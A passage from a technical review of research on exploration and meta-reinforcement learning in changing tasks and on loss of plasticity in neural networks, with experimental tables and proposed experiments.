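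Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits its score and that any agent that stops learning is suboptimal. If the predictor stops learning, it is identical to the frozen predictor and the score is zero. If the policy stops changing, the agent's behaviour becomes regular, the predictor can learn it completely, and further learning no longer reduces its errors. The result follows largely from how they define the goal, which counts only the benefits of continued learning. It doesn't show that a robot rewarded for deliveries must keep learning. The colour task is better evidence for that kind of claim, because its loss measures only prediction accuracy.

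The experiments removed the external environment, so the agent observed only its own actions. At each step, a policy network planned ten actions ahead, adjusted itself to raise the score, and acted. A linear predictor then learned from the result. When the policy was a deep linear network, whose layers only multiply and add, the agent sustained its score. Its actions formed a wave that kept changing, so the predictor had to keep learning. Wider networks scored slightly higher and deeper ones much higher.

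When the policy was a ReLU network, a common nonlinear type, the score collapsed and the actions had no predictable structure. Lewandowski and colleagues relate this to loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn, but acknowledge that their training method may be partly responsible because it becomes unstable in deep networks. They tested networks of at most four layers, so the comparison is weak evidence about nonlinear networks in general.

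Nothing outside these agents changed, so the nonstationarity came from the agents themselves. Once the predictor had learned a pattern, repeating it no longer raised the score, so the policy switched to another pattern and the predictor had to learn again. The agents completely controlled what they observed, but their goal still required them to keep adapting.

### A changing world or a large one?

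Continual learning can therefore help when h is zero, and it may not be possible to tell from an agent's behaviour whether its world is changing or merely too large for it to model. In a second version of the colour task, the agent could stay in one place while someone keeps repainting that place black or white. If the colour changes in the same random pattern as it does for the wandering agent, both agents receive the same kind of observations and should adjust their predictions in the same way. An experimenter could tell the two worlds apart by giving each agent a position sensor. The wandering agent could then learn the colour of each of the twenty places once, while the agent in the repainted place would have to keep looking.

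## Do agents trained on changing tasks learn to explore?

Theory can show when exploration would increase an agent's reward, but training experiments are needed to find out whether agents learn to explore. Some experiments so far vary how long each task lasts, while others vary the number of tasks or how far ahead training credits actions for later rewards. Most also judge exploration by the reward that follows, although an agent can earn more reward without exploring more.

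### Three proposed conditions

Rentschler and Roberts trained agents only to earn reward, with no bonus for trying new things. They set out three conditions for exploration: tasks repeat, the agent remembers earlier episodes, and training credits actions for rewards that come much later. They weakened each in turn.

The researchers fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.2 to predict the future reward of each possible action from a record of past actions and rewards. The agent then took the action with the highest predicted reward. One task was a three-armed bandit with one pull per episode. The other was Frozen Lake, a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole and earns more for getting there faster.

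After each episode, a new bandit or map replaced the old one with probability 1/n (the change rate), so a regime lasted n episodes on average. On the scale used below, 0 is the average for random actions and 1 is the average for an agent that already knows what to do. The table also includes two hand-written rules, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy. The ε-greedy rule usually pulls the arm with the best results so far and sometimes picks one at random.

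| Average regime n | Bandit, ε-greedy | Bandit, Thompson sampling | Bandit, trained agent | Gridworld, trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

The trained agent beat both rules in the bandit, and its scores fell as regimes got shorter. At n = 1, its bandit score was indistinguishable from that of random play.

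The scores also depended on how much of its history the agent could see, which was the last 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) in the runs above. With n at 30, its bandit score fell to 0.547 with 64 tokens and to about zero with 32. Gridworld episodes take up more tokens, and there the score had already dropped from 0.670 to 0.120 at 256 tokens. But a longer memory was not always better, since the bandit agent scored 0.792 with 256 tokens, more than with 1,024.

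*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) provides some further support for the memory condition. Its agent keeps a summary of each earlier episode. In mazes with a reward only at the goal, the agent moved into new areas and repeated fewer of its earlier routes than agents with other kinds of memory.

### What do the scores measure?

Rentschler and Roberts measure exploration by total reward, reasoning that agents that explore find better strategies. But reward also depends on how long the agent can use what it finds. At n = 1, each bandit disappears after one pull, so even a perfect player would score 0.

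The same is true to a lesser degree at n = 3. Suppose each arm's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and every regime lasts exactly three pulls. Random play then earns 0.5 per pull on average, and always pulling the best arm earns 0.75. The best strategy for a player without prior information is to stay with an arm that succeeds and try a new one after a first failure. This earns about 0.57 per pull, which is a score of 0.28. The trained agent did about as well, scoring 0.325 with a margin of error of 0.08, so its low score doesn't necessarily mean it failed to learn something useful.

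That strategy also never gives up expected reward to get information. After one failure, an arm's expected chance of success is 1/3, while an untried arm's is 1/2, so switching gives the higher expected reward on the next pull. An agent can therefore score well above zero in short regimes without any capability-seeking.

Training also gave less credit for future rewards when regimes were short, because credit stopped at the end of each regime. The discount factor was 0.9 per episode. With h = 1/n, the effective horizon formula gives a benefit that lasts until the next change a value of 7.7 episodes of reward at n = 30, 5.3 at n = 10, 2.5 at n = 3 and 1 at n = 1.

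The longest average regime was 30 episodes, and no agent trained on a task that never changed. An agent trained on a fixed task could store the best action in its weights and would have no reason to explore. The experiment therefore covers only the range where faster change makes exploration less useful. It cannot show whether agents explore more when the task sometimes changes than when it never does.

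The agents' movements in the gridworld are more direct evidence of exploration than their scores. In one map, they spent 85 per cent of the first three episodes on the starting square and the square next to it, and 9 per cent in holes. In episodes 4 to 7 they ranged more widely. From episode 8 they almost never fell into a hole and spent more time at the goal. In other runs, some agents never found the goal, and some wasted time walking into walls.

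### Can agents fail to explore when all three conditions hold?

Repeated tasks, memory and credit for later rewards are not sufficient for an agent to learn to explore, a possibility that Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge. Norman and Clune's RL² agents had all three, but most of them learned to pull only the safe arm. RL² also failed in two tests set in rooms and mazes, where it averaged 0.2 and 0 units of reward. When Norman and Clune trained separate policies to explore and exploit, the policies averaged 2.0 and 0.47 in the same tests. HyperX, a method that rewards the agent for visiting new states and gradually removes this bonus during training, averaged −0.2 and 0.07.

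Rentschler and Roberts may have avoided this failure because they collected their training data by taking random actions. The network was therefore trained on results from every arm, including arms it would not have chosen itself, and could learn to use good arms before it had to find them. Norman and Clune's RL² agents learned from their own choices, so they could no longer learn this once they stopped exploring. The safe arm in their bandit also meant that agents gave up more reward by exploring early.

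### Exploration without a long credit horizon

To test the third condition, Rentschler and Roberts set the discount factor between episodes to zero. The score fell from 0.670 to 0.408 in the gridworld but hardly fell in the bandit, even though an agent in the bandit was then trained to maximize only its next reward.

Rentschler and Roberts propose an explanation that they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. When the agent gets no credit for later episodes, the network learns to predict the immediate reward of each arm. If each prediction were a random draw from the plausible values, choosing the arm with the highest prediction would be Thompson sampling. Neural networks usually learn to predict an average instead, but small differences in a long and irregular history can change a transformer's output in ways that look random. Before each test, Rentschler and Roberts had filled the agent's history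 with the results of random actions.

As evidence, they ran the agent many times on the same bandit with different histories. Its choices varied a lot at first and became more consistent as it gained experience. They suggest that the network predicts the range of future rewards less accurately in more complicated tasks, so this effect can't fully replace credit for later episodes. They acknowledge that they have not established the mechanism theoretically.

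A simpler possibility is that the agent always pulls the arm with the highest expected reward. Such an agent will also leave an arm that gives less reward than expected, as in the three-pull example. Its early choices will vary between runs because its early results do, and they will settle down later. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter could check how often the agent pulls an arm that looks worse than another on the evidence so far. Thompson sampling regularly pulls such arms, while a purely greedy agent with accurate estimates never does.

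### Giving credit for later attempts

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested the credit horizon in more realistic tasks. Its method, LaMer, trains a language model over three attempts at each task. If an attempt fails, the agent writes a short reflection on what went wrong and starts again from the same position. The record of the attempt and the reflection stay in the agent's context, and its weights do not change between attempts.

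For an action at step t of attempt n, training uses the return

G(n, t) = g(n, t) + Σ δ^(m−n) · g(m, 0),

where the sum is over all later attempts m. The first term, g(n, t), is the discounted reward from step t to the end of the current attempt. Each g(m, 0) is the discounted reward of a whole later attempt, and δ is a second discount factor that applies once per attempt. In most runs δ was 0.6. If the third attempt then earns 1 unit, actions in the second attempt get 0.6 units of credit for it and actions in the first get 0.36. With δ at zero, an action would get credit only for its own attempt, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

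Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on four kinds of task and used three of them for their main comparison. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. In MineSweeper, it uncovers safe squares without hitting hidden mines. In Webshop, it must find and buy a product that matches a description. The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the ordinary method that did best overall, by the percentage of tasks each agent solved within one, two or three attempts.

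| Task | Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer's agent did worse than the ordinarily trained agent on the first attempt and much better by the third, as we would expect from an agent that gives up some early success to get information. But the weaker start could also be due to less practice at first attempts. Both methods used 24 attempts per task for each update. Under ordinary training, all 24 were first attempts, while under LaMer only eight were.

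In Sokoban, an agent can improve between attempts without discovering anything hidden. The whole board is visible from the start, so the agent probably did better on later attempts by correcting its plans. In MineSweeper, by contrast, a failed attempt can reveal where a mine is.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how varied the agents' behavior was, by sampling many attempts at the same task and calculating the entropy of the action sequences. The untrained model's behavior was the most varied. LaMer preserved more of this variety than ordinary training did, which reduced it greatly. Variety alone is weak evidence of useful exploration, since the untrained model solved fewer than 7 per cent of tasks on its first attempt.

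Raising δ gives more credit to later attempts, but this did not always improve results. Values around 0.6 worked best in Sokoban and Webshop, while MineSweeper benefited from a higher value of about 0.9.

Credit for later attempts was not enough on its own. The agent also needed its reflections to make good use of earlier attempts. It solved 56.4 per cent of Sokoban tasks within three attempts when it kept only its reflections, but 34.8 per cent when it kept only the raw record of its earlier attempts, which was fewer than the agent with ordinary training solved.

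LaMer is evidence that agents can learn to use early attempts to do better in later ones, and that the credit horizon used in training, which was varied by changing δ, affects how well they do so. It doesn't test the effect of environmental change, because each task stayed the same through all of its attempts.

A follow-up method, *MAGE* (2026), rewards improvement from one episode to the next. If three episodes earn 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9, the improvements are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.8. Before discounting, these add up to 0.9, the reward of the last episode. The agent can therefore make up fully for a poor early episode, which removes one reason not to explore.

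### More reward without more exploration

Training can make an agent better at bandits but less likely to explore. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained language models on many different five-armed bandits of 50 pulls each. Some models learned from the bandit's own rewards, while others were rewarded for matching the choices of UCB, a standard rule that gives a bonus to rarely tried arms.

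The trained models earned about as much as UCB and Thompson sampling, even in games six times as long as those in training. But they were more likely than untrained models to stop exploring too early and then do very badly. The models that learned to imitate UCB often earned more than UCB, because they were quicker to abandon an arm after a few poor results. This greedier strategy raised the average reward but also made the worst failures more common. Someone who looked only at average reward would have concluded that the models had learned to explore well.

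*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) separates the two skills by having one agent explore and another use the results. The agents play ten games in a row that share a hidden pattern. In one example, the agent guesses a number between 1 and 1,000 and is told after each guess whether the number is higher or lower. The number is always one of a small set. An agent that notices this can stop searching the whole range and try the numbers it has already seen.

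Mittal and colleagues trained one agent on whole sequences of games and another on single games. On number guessing, the agent trained on sequences earned 5.8 out of a possible 10 units over a sequence, while the one trained on single games earned 3.4. To find out why, they let one agent play the first few games and then gave its complete record to the other. Changing only the first agent isolates the effect of the information it gathers, and changing only the second isolates the effect of how it uses that information.

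Most of the sequence-trained agent's advantage came from using information better. When it replaced the single-game agent as explorer, later reward rose by 1 to 17 per cent, depending on when the agents switched and which one played afterwards. Replacing the single-game agent after the switch raised later reward by 13 to 30 per cent. The task partly explains this, because any agent that guesses the number correctly learns what it was, and so gathers useful information without trying to. In other games, the balance between exploring and using information varied.

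### Training on fixed and varied tasks

*Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning* (Ha and Jeong, 2022) includes the condition missing from Rentschler and Roberts's experiment. Ha and Jeong trained groups of 100 agents to search for good combinations of 15 yes-or-no choices. Each choice affected the value of others, so an agent that improved one choice at a time could get stuck before finding the best combination. At every step, an agent could see the solutions and payoffs of three other agents.

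When Ha and Jeong trained agents on a new problem every round, the agents learned a general method. An agent copied the best solution it could see if it was better than its own, and otherwise searched at random. This method averaged 83.0, compared with 77.5 for the best hand-written rule. When training used only one or ten fixed problems, the agents converged on a single solution and did not learn a general way to search.

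Studies of prediction find a similar effect. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that transformers trained on few tasks behave as if they had memorised them, and that training on more varied tasks shifts them towards a general method. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) finds that models need both varied environments and a long enough record of experience to learn how a new environment works. In both studies, the models do not choose actions to get information.

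Training on varied games also helped Mittal and colleagues' agents. A model trained on four kinds of game together performed 19 per cent better on average than models each trained on a single kind. When the researchers left one kind out of training and tested the model on it, the model still performed 14 per cent better on average than its untrained version.

These results fit the argument that variety makes learning worthwhile. But in all of them, as in Lange and Sprekeler's bandits, the task changes only between lifetimes, so they provide little evidence about the effect of change within a lifetime.

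### Change within a lifetime

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, had earlier trained a similar agent on records in which the Frozen Lake map changed every 20 to 40 episodes. In tests, the map changed without warning after 30 episodes. The agent's reward dropped and then recovered almost completely, so it had learned to ignore experience from the old map.

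However, the agent had not learned to explore well. Unless the experimenters made it take random actions at the start, it settled into poor routes and often walked the same loop until time ran out. Practice with changing maps had taught it to update its behavior when it had new evidence, but not to look for that evidence. Training credited its actions only for rewards within the same episode, and Rentschler and Roberts suggested crediting them for rewards in later episodes as one remedy.

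An earlier bandit experiment has a similar limitation. The agents in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) adjusted faster to new results when the arms' reward probabilities changed quickly, and they did better than several standard bandit algorithms. But the two arms' probabilities always added up to 1, so pulling either arm gave the same information about both, and the agents never had to pull the worse arm to learn more. Their faster adjustment is therefore not evidence that they explored more.

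Training can also prepare an agent for a change before it happens. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) describes a method that learns a reward signal for training new agents. In each lifetime of 1,000 episodes, two objects swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned signal began to penalise the agent for its current strategy. The agent then made more random choices and recovered faster after the swap. Since the swaps always came at the same times, the signal could have depended on timing alone, so the result is not evidence about changes an agent can't predict.

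Run and Ding argue that what an agent learns about change depends on whether its training includes experience that was once useful and has become misleading. If old experience is always reliable in training, the agent learns to trust it. They also warn that an agent might pass a test with changing tasks by giving more weight to recent experience, a strategy that would fail when an old task comes back.

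### An experiment that would isolate the effect of change

None of these experiments varies the change rate from zero to a very high value while keeping everything else the same and measuring exploration directly. A suitable experiment could use bandits, for which the value of information is easy to calculate. All agents would have the same network, memory, discount factor and number of training steps. The conditions would differ only in when the bandit changes. The table gives the theory's prediction for each condition.

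| Training condition | Predicted exploration |
|---|---|
| one bandit that never changes | none, because the weights can store the best arm |
| a new bandit in each lifetime, with no change during it | at the start of each lifetime |
| occasional changes during a lifetime, without warning | at the start, and again after rewards fall |
| a new bandit after every pull | none, because no information lasts |

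The experimenters would have to separate the effect of the rate of change from that of the number of different tasks. In 3,000 training episodes, an agent whose task changes every 30 episodes sees about 100 tasks, while one whose task changes every three episodes sees about 1,000. If the second agent explored differently, it could be because it had seen more tasks. Drawing all tasks from the same limited pool, and repeating the experiment with pools of different sizes, would show how much each factor contributes.

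After training, every agent would play the same set of new bandits with its weights fixed. For each pull, the experimenters would calculate how much expected reward the agent gave up compared with the best-looking arm, and how much it could expect to learn in return. They would also give each agent's record to the same second player, as Mittal and colleagues did, to see how useful the information was. They would then compare each agent with the best possible policy for its training condition, to separate the behavior that training produced from the behavior that would have earned the most reward. Each condition would need many training runs, because Lange and Sprekeler found that identical training near a boundary can produce some agents that explore and others that never do.

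The amount of text a language model can read limits how long its lifetimes can be. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trained a model over several episodes in five environments, but the model could read only 32,000 tokens, which kept its lifetimes fairly short. A lifetime with several changes, and enough time after each to benefit from exploring, would need more tokens. To test agents, experimenters could adapt *AdaExploreBench* (2026), in which the rules change without warning and the agent has to notice, revise its ideas and explore again. The benchmark tests agents that are already trained, so researchers would still have to train agents in environments that change at different rates to find out which training makes them explore again.

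## Can constant change destroy the ability to learn?

Training on many tasks can make an agent quick to adapt, as RL² agents are on new bandits. But a neural network that trains on one task after another can slowly lose the ability to learn new ones. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, though Abel and colleagues use the word "plasticity" in a different sense. A network that has lost plasticity does badly on new tasks even after training on them, whereas forgetting means doing badly on old tasks.

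### Image tasks and a simulated ant

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on thousands of small tasks made from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task, a network was trained on 1,200 pictures to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, and then tested on 200 others. It kept most of its weights when it moved on to a new pair. The tasks did not get harder, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

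The networks got up to 88 per cent of the test pictures right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse. In an earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), accuracy fell from 89 to 77 per cent. Performance often improved over the first tasks before it declined, so a short experiment could have shown only the improvement. In another test, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, five at a time. It did better than a network trained from scratch at first, but fell behind after 40 kinds and ended 5 per cent less accurate.

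The same group then trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk forwards. The friction between its feet and the floor changed every 2 million steps, so it had to learn a new way of walking each time. It learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm widely used for robots and language models. PPO did well until the first change in friction and then got worse and worse. Better settings for the optimiser, which determines the size of each weight update, reduced the decline but did not prevent it.

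PPO also collapsed when the friction never changed. Its reward rose for about 3 million steps, but by 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. So loss of plasticity doesn't require a changing environment. As a reinforcement-learning agent improves, it acts differently and meets different situations, so its training data change even when h is zero. Dohare and colleagues think forgetting also contributed to this collapse, because the agent lost a good way of walking and then could not relearn it.

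### What goes wrong inside the network?

Only the learner's weights differ between the first task and the thousandth. They start as small random numbers and end up fitted to the latest task. Dohare and colleagues found three changes that accompany the loss of plasticity.

Some units become inactive, or "dead". In the most common type of network, a unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If the total is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its incoming weights make no difference to the network's error, so training doesn't change them and the unit stays dead. In a long series of tasks with scrambled images of handwritten digits, up to a quarter of the units died within 800 tasks.

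The weights also grow. An update of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10 per cent, but a weight of 1 by only 1 per cent. Large weights can make the error much more sensitive to weight changes in some directions than in others. This slows learning because a step size small enough to be safe in the sensitive directions is too small in the others.

Finally, the network's internal features become less varied, as many units come to respond to inputs in nearly the same way. Dohare and colleagues measure this by the effective rank of a layer,

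effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ),

where pₖ is the share of the layer's activity that lies along its kth independent direction. If two directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 2. If one has 99 per cent, it is about 1.06, so the layer has hardly more than one feature for a new task to build on.

None of these changes fully explains the loss. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, made plasticity loss worse in the digit tasks but left all three measures roughly unchanged. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) reports similar mismatches in language models. Of the three models it examined closely, the one with 12 million parameters had the most severe loss, but its share of inactive units stopped rising early on. In a model with 106 million parameters, the weights shrank for a long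 period while learning got worse.

A more recent explanation concerns the curvature of the error, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights change. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, by Prakash, He and colleagues, finds that most of the useful directions of curvature disappear before a network fails to learn a new task. Gradient descent, which follows the slope of the error downhill, then becomes ineffective. This collapse is already present at the start of the new task, so it is better evidence of a cause than a measure that changes only alongside the failure. *SingularClip* (2026) proposes a way to prevent the collapse and reviews several related explanations.

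### Does faster or more abrupt change do more damage?

Dohare and colleagues varied the rate of change in the digit tasks by scrambling the images in a new way after every 10,000, 100,000 or 1 million examples. Performance fell from task to task at all three rates.

The abruptness of each change seems to matter more. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained a network to memorise random labels for images of digits, then repeatedly replaced the labels with new random ones. When the labels changed all at once, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to chance within 50 tasks. When they changed in 50 small stages instead, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Liu and Mou explain that after a small change, the best weights for the new task are close to the old ones, so gradient descent can follow them, whereas after a large change it may get stuck in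 a poor solution.

The gradual version first blended the old labels into complete uncertainty, then into the new labels. This may have partly undone the network's memorisation, which an ordinary gradual change would not do. But mixing examples from old and new tasks also preserved plasticity, including in language tasks, so the result doesn't depend entirely on that procedure. Gradual change doesn't always preserve plasticity, though. In one of Dohare and colleagues' experiments, the inputs changed slowly, one bit at a time, and a very small network's errors still grew with every type of unit they tried.

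Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compared language models trained on changing and unchanging data. In the changing condition, the models trained on eight languages in turn, switching every 5 billion tokens. At intervals, the researchers trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly it improved. The larger models at first got better at learning Vietnamese, but every model eventually got worse at it. A 27-million-parameter model fell below its starting level after 320 billion tokens when the languages changed, and after 475 billion when it trained on a constant mixture of the eight. In this model, changing the language sped up a decline that would have happened anyway.

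Larger models held out for longer. The decline began after about

1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of parameters outside the model's vocabulary table. Doubling P therefore delays the decline by a factor of only about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens, but this is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiment had 314 million. The effect was also small enough that differences between the training languages often hid it.

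### Remedies

One remedy is to keep the weights small. L2 regularisation does this by penalising large weights in the training objective. Shrink and Perturb shrinks the weights and adds a little random noise, which can revive dead units.

Dohare and colleagues' own remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces the least useful units. It scores each unit by the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent examples. At intervals, it gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement does not disturb what the network already does. The new unit's score therefore starts at zero, so it is exempt from replacement for a while. Replacements are rare, with about one every 200 updates in one layer of 512 units.

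This method maintained performance on the image tasks and, with a little L2 regularisation, on the ant. L2 regularisation alone also prevented performance on the ant from collapsing, but only at strengths that kept the agent from finding the best ways of walking.

A simpler remedy is to reset the whole network whenever the task changes. This restores plasticity but discards any learning that could help with the next task. On the 5,000th ImageNet task, a network with continual backpropagation reached its best accuracy in 10 passes through the data, while a fresh network needed about 125. An agent that keeps few records of its past experience would also have to start again with clumsy attempts after each reset.

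Later work has not shown that any one remedy is best. In tests by Prakash and colleagues, L2 regularisation failed on the ImageNet tasks and continual backpropagation failed when new kinds of object were added over time, although each had succeeded on the corresponding task in Dohare and colleagues' work. Combining L2 regularisation with a penalty for low effective rank worked in all of their tests. Liu and Mou found that L2 regularisation protected a large image network but hardly helped a small one, and that resetting inactive units barely helped language models. How well each remedy works therefore seems to depend on the network, the task and how carefully researchers tune it.

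Other proposals change the learning rate or the number of policies an agent keeps. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) finds that raising the effective learning rate again can restore much of a network's early ability to learn new features. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) suggests that a reinforcement-learning agent should keep several related policies instead of one specialised policy, so that it has more starting points for adapting again.

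### Uncertain value estimates under friction and paralysis

*Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2025) combines a remedy for plasticity loss with a reason to explore. PPO trains two networks, one that chooses actions and another, the critic, that predicts future reward. The paper replaces the ordinary critic, which predicts a single number, with an evidential critic that predicts a distribution, which also shows how uncertain the prediction is. When the environment changes, this uncertainty should rise, increasing the critic's training error so that it keeps learning.

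The same uncertainty can guide exploration. PPO normally reinforces an action according to its advantage, which is how much better it is than the critic expected. Akgül and colleagues replace this with

mean advantage + κ · (standard deviation of the advantage),

so the agent gets extra credit for actions whose value is uncertain. Setting κ to zero removes this bonus but keeps the evidential critic, which makes it possible to test the two parts separately.

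The experiments used two simulated robots, the ant and a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. In one set of tests, the friction rose or fell in 15 stages of 500,000 steps. In the other, selected joints lost a quarter of their full strength at each stage until they were paralysed, then regained it at the same rate. The table gives the average reward over all of training. PFO is an earlier method that modifies PPO to preserve plasticity. The last column covers two ways of calculating the bonus.

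| Tests | PPO | PFO | Evidential critic, no bonus | Evidential critic with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing friction | 2,406 | 2,279 | 2,658 | 2,908 to 2,962 |
| Paralysis | 2,133 | 2,184 | 2,643 | 2,781 to 2,828 |

The evidential critic accounted for most of the improvement under paralysis and about half of it under changing friction. However, the agent did better without the bonus when two of the ant's back legs were affected.

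These are good results for adaptation but weaker evidence about plasticity, because a critic that made better predictions from the start would also raise the reward. The friction tests lasted 7.5 million steps, compared with 50 million in Dohare and colleagues' test with constant friction, and each change in friction was small. Akgül and colleagues did not compare their method with L2 regularisation or continual backpropagation. Exploration and plasticity may also be hard to separate in PPO. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that the randomness of an agent's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses.

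### Why meta-learning has the opposite effect

An agent with thousands of tasks ahead of it would benefit greatly from staying able to learn. Ordinary continual learning gives it no credit for that. If θ stands for the network's weights and L for its error, each update in continual learning tries to reduce

Lₜ(θ),

the error on the current task t. Meta-learning tries to reduce the average, over many tasks i, of

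Lᵢ(Aᵢ(θ)),

where Aᵢ(θ) is the agent after it has adapted to task i. The second formula scores the agent on how well it does after adapting, so training favours weights that adapt well.

As an invented example, suppose two sets of weights both have an error of 0.1 on the current task. After ten updates on a new task, the first would have an error of 0.2 and the second 0.6. Continual learning would not favour either set, and the weights may drift from the first to the second. Meta-learning over tasks like the new one would favour the first.

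The two kinds of experiment also differ in other ways, as a comparison of RL² with the PPO ant shows.

| | RL² | PPO ant |
|---|---|---|
| Order of tasks | random, with updates that average over many | one at a time, each for millions of steps |
| Memory of recent experience | lasts for a whole trial | none beyond what the weights store |
| Credit horizon | all episodes in the trial | the current episode |
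| Where adaptation takes place | activations, with fixed weights | weights |

The ant's episodes last at most 1,000 steps, and its friction changes only between episodes, so no action can get credit for reward earned after a change. A longer credit horizon alone would not solve this, because PPO estimates how much reward the current policy would earn if it stayed the same. It doesn't estimate how easily later updates could improve that policy.

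*Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that the training objective matters. The researchers trained networks on sequences of up to 20 image tasks and tested how well they could learn later tasks from ten examples. This ability stayed about the same or improved slightly over the sequence with most ordinary methods, but it fell with a method that protects old knowledge by restricting weight changes. The researchers then added a meta-learning step in which the network practised adapting to a few examples from the next one to three tasks before training on them. For many methods, this made the network better at learning still later tasks, which it had not practised.

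The step requires examples from future tasks, which an agent in a changing world would not normally have, and 20 tasks may be too few to cause severe plasticity loss. But the order of the main tasks stayed the same, so the experiment shows that training can reward a network for getting better at learning during a sequence, and that the network can improve as a result. Designers can reward other abilities in the same way. For example, *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) describes rewarding a network for not forgetting by testing it on all its tasks so far after it learns a new one.

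### Adapting in the weights or in the activations

How fast the environment changes can affect whether a network adapts through its weights or its activations. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) tested this with small transformers. In one task, the network saw ten points from a curve and had to predict another point on it. The researchers varied how much the curve changed between training steps and how noisy the points were. They then showed the network points from a different curve and checked whether its answer followed those points or the curve stored in its weights.

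The network stored the curve in its weights and ignored the points when the curve stayed the same, but relied on the points when the curve changed quickly and the points were accurate. This matches Stephens's conclusion about when animals benefit from learning. There was an exception in a second task, labelling written characters. When the examples were always correct, the network kept using them even though the labels never changed, probably because copying a label was easier than memorising more than 1,600 of them.

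The curves in this experiment came one after another, as in continual learning, yet the network learned to adapt. Each question came with new evidence about the current curve, and training scored the network's answer. When the curves changed rapidly, training could not fit the weights to each one in time, so the network could answer well only by using that evidence. By contrast, the ant's friction stayed the same for 2 million steps, so PPO had plenty of time to fit its weights to each floor.

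An agent that adapts through its activations does not have to change its weights after training, but this works only if the new task is similar enough to those in training. Dohare and colleagues make this objection to methods that train in advance for fast adaptation, since the range of tasks in the real world can itself change. An agent that meets a kind of task unlike those in training may need to update its weights, and meta-learning does not guarantee that it can still learn that way. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' models lost plasticity even on a constant mixture of languages, so long meta-training on a constant mixture of tasks might also reduce plasticity.

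### Can the amount of change predict how an agent will behave?

The amount of change in training is a poor predictor of how well an agent will learn in a new environment unless we also know the order of the changes, what the agent remembers and what it is trained to maximise. Suppose two delivery robots train in the same 1,000 office layouts, and their environments change equally often and by the same amount. The first sees the layouts in random order, remembers its whole time in each one, and trains to maximise its total deliveries there. The second trains in one layout until it does well, then moves on to the next, and remembers only the last few seconds. In a new building, the first robot may search the corridors and find good routes without any change to its weights. The second may follow habits from its last layout, and may even learn the new building more slowly than an untrained robot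 would.

The effect of faster change also depends on how training works. If the robots have memory and training scores them after they have had time to adapt, shorter regimes can push them to rely on recent evidence, as long as each regime lasts long enough for them to use it. If they can adapt only through weight updates, shorter regimes just give them less time to learn each layout.

Two tests would distinguish the robots better than a record of how often their environments changed. In the first, experimenters would fix each robot's weights and measure how much it improves over its first hours in a new building. In the second, they would let the weights change and compare the robot's progress with a new network's progress after the same amount of training. A robot could do well on the first test and badly on the second, because adapting within a task and learning new kinds of task depend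 on different parts of the system.

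## What does this imply for deployed agents?

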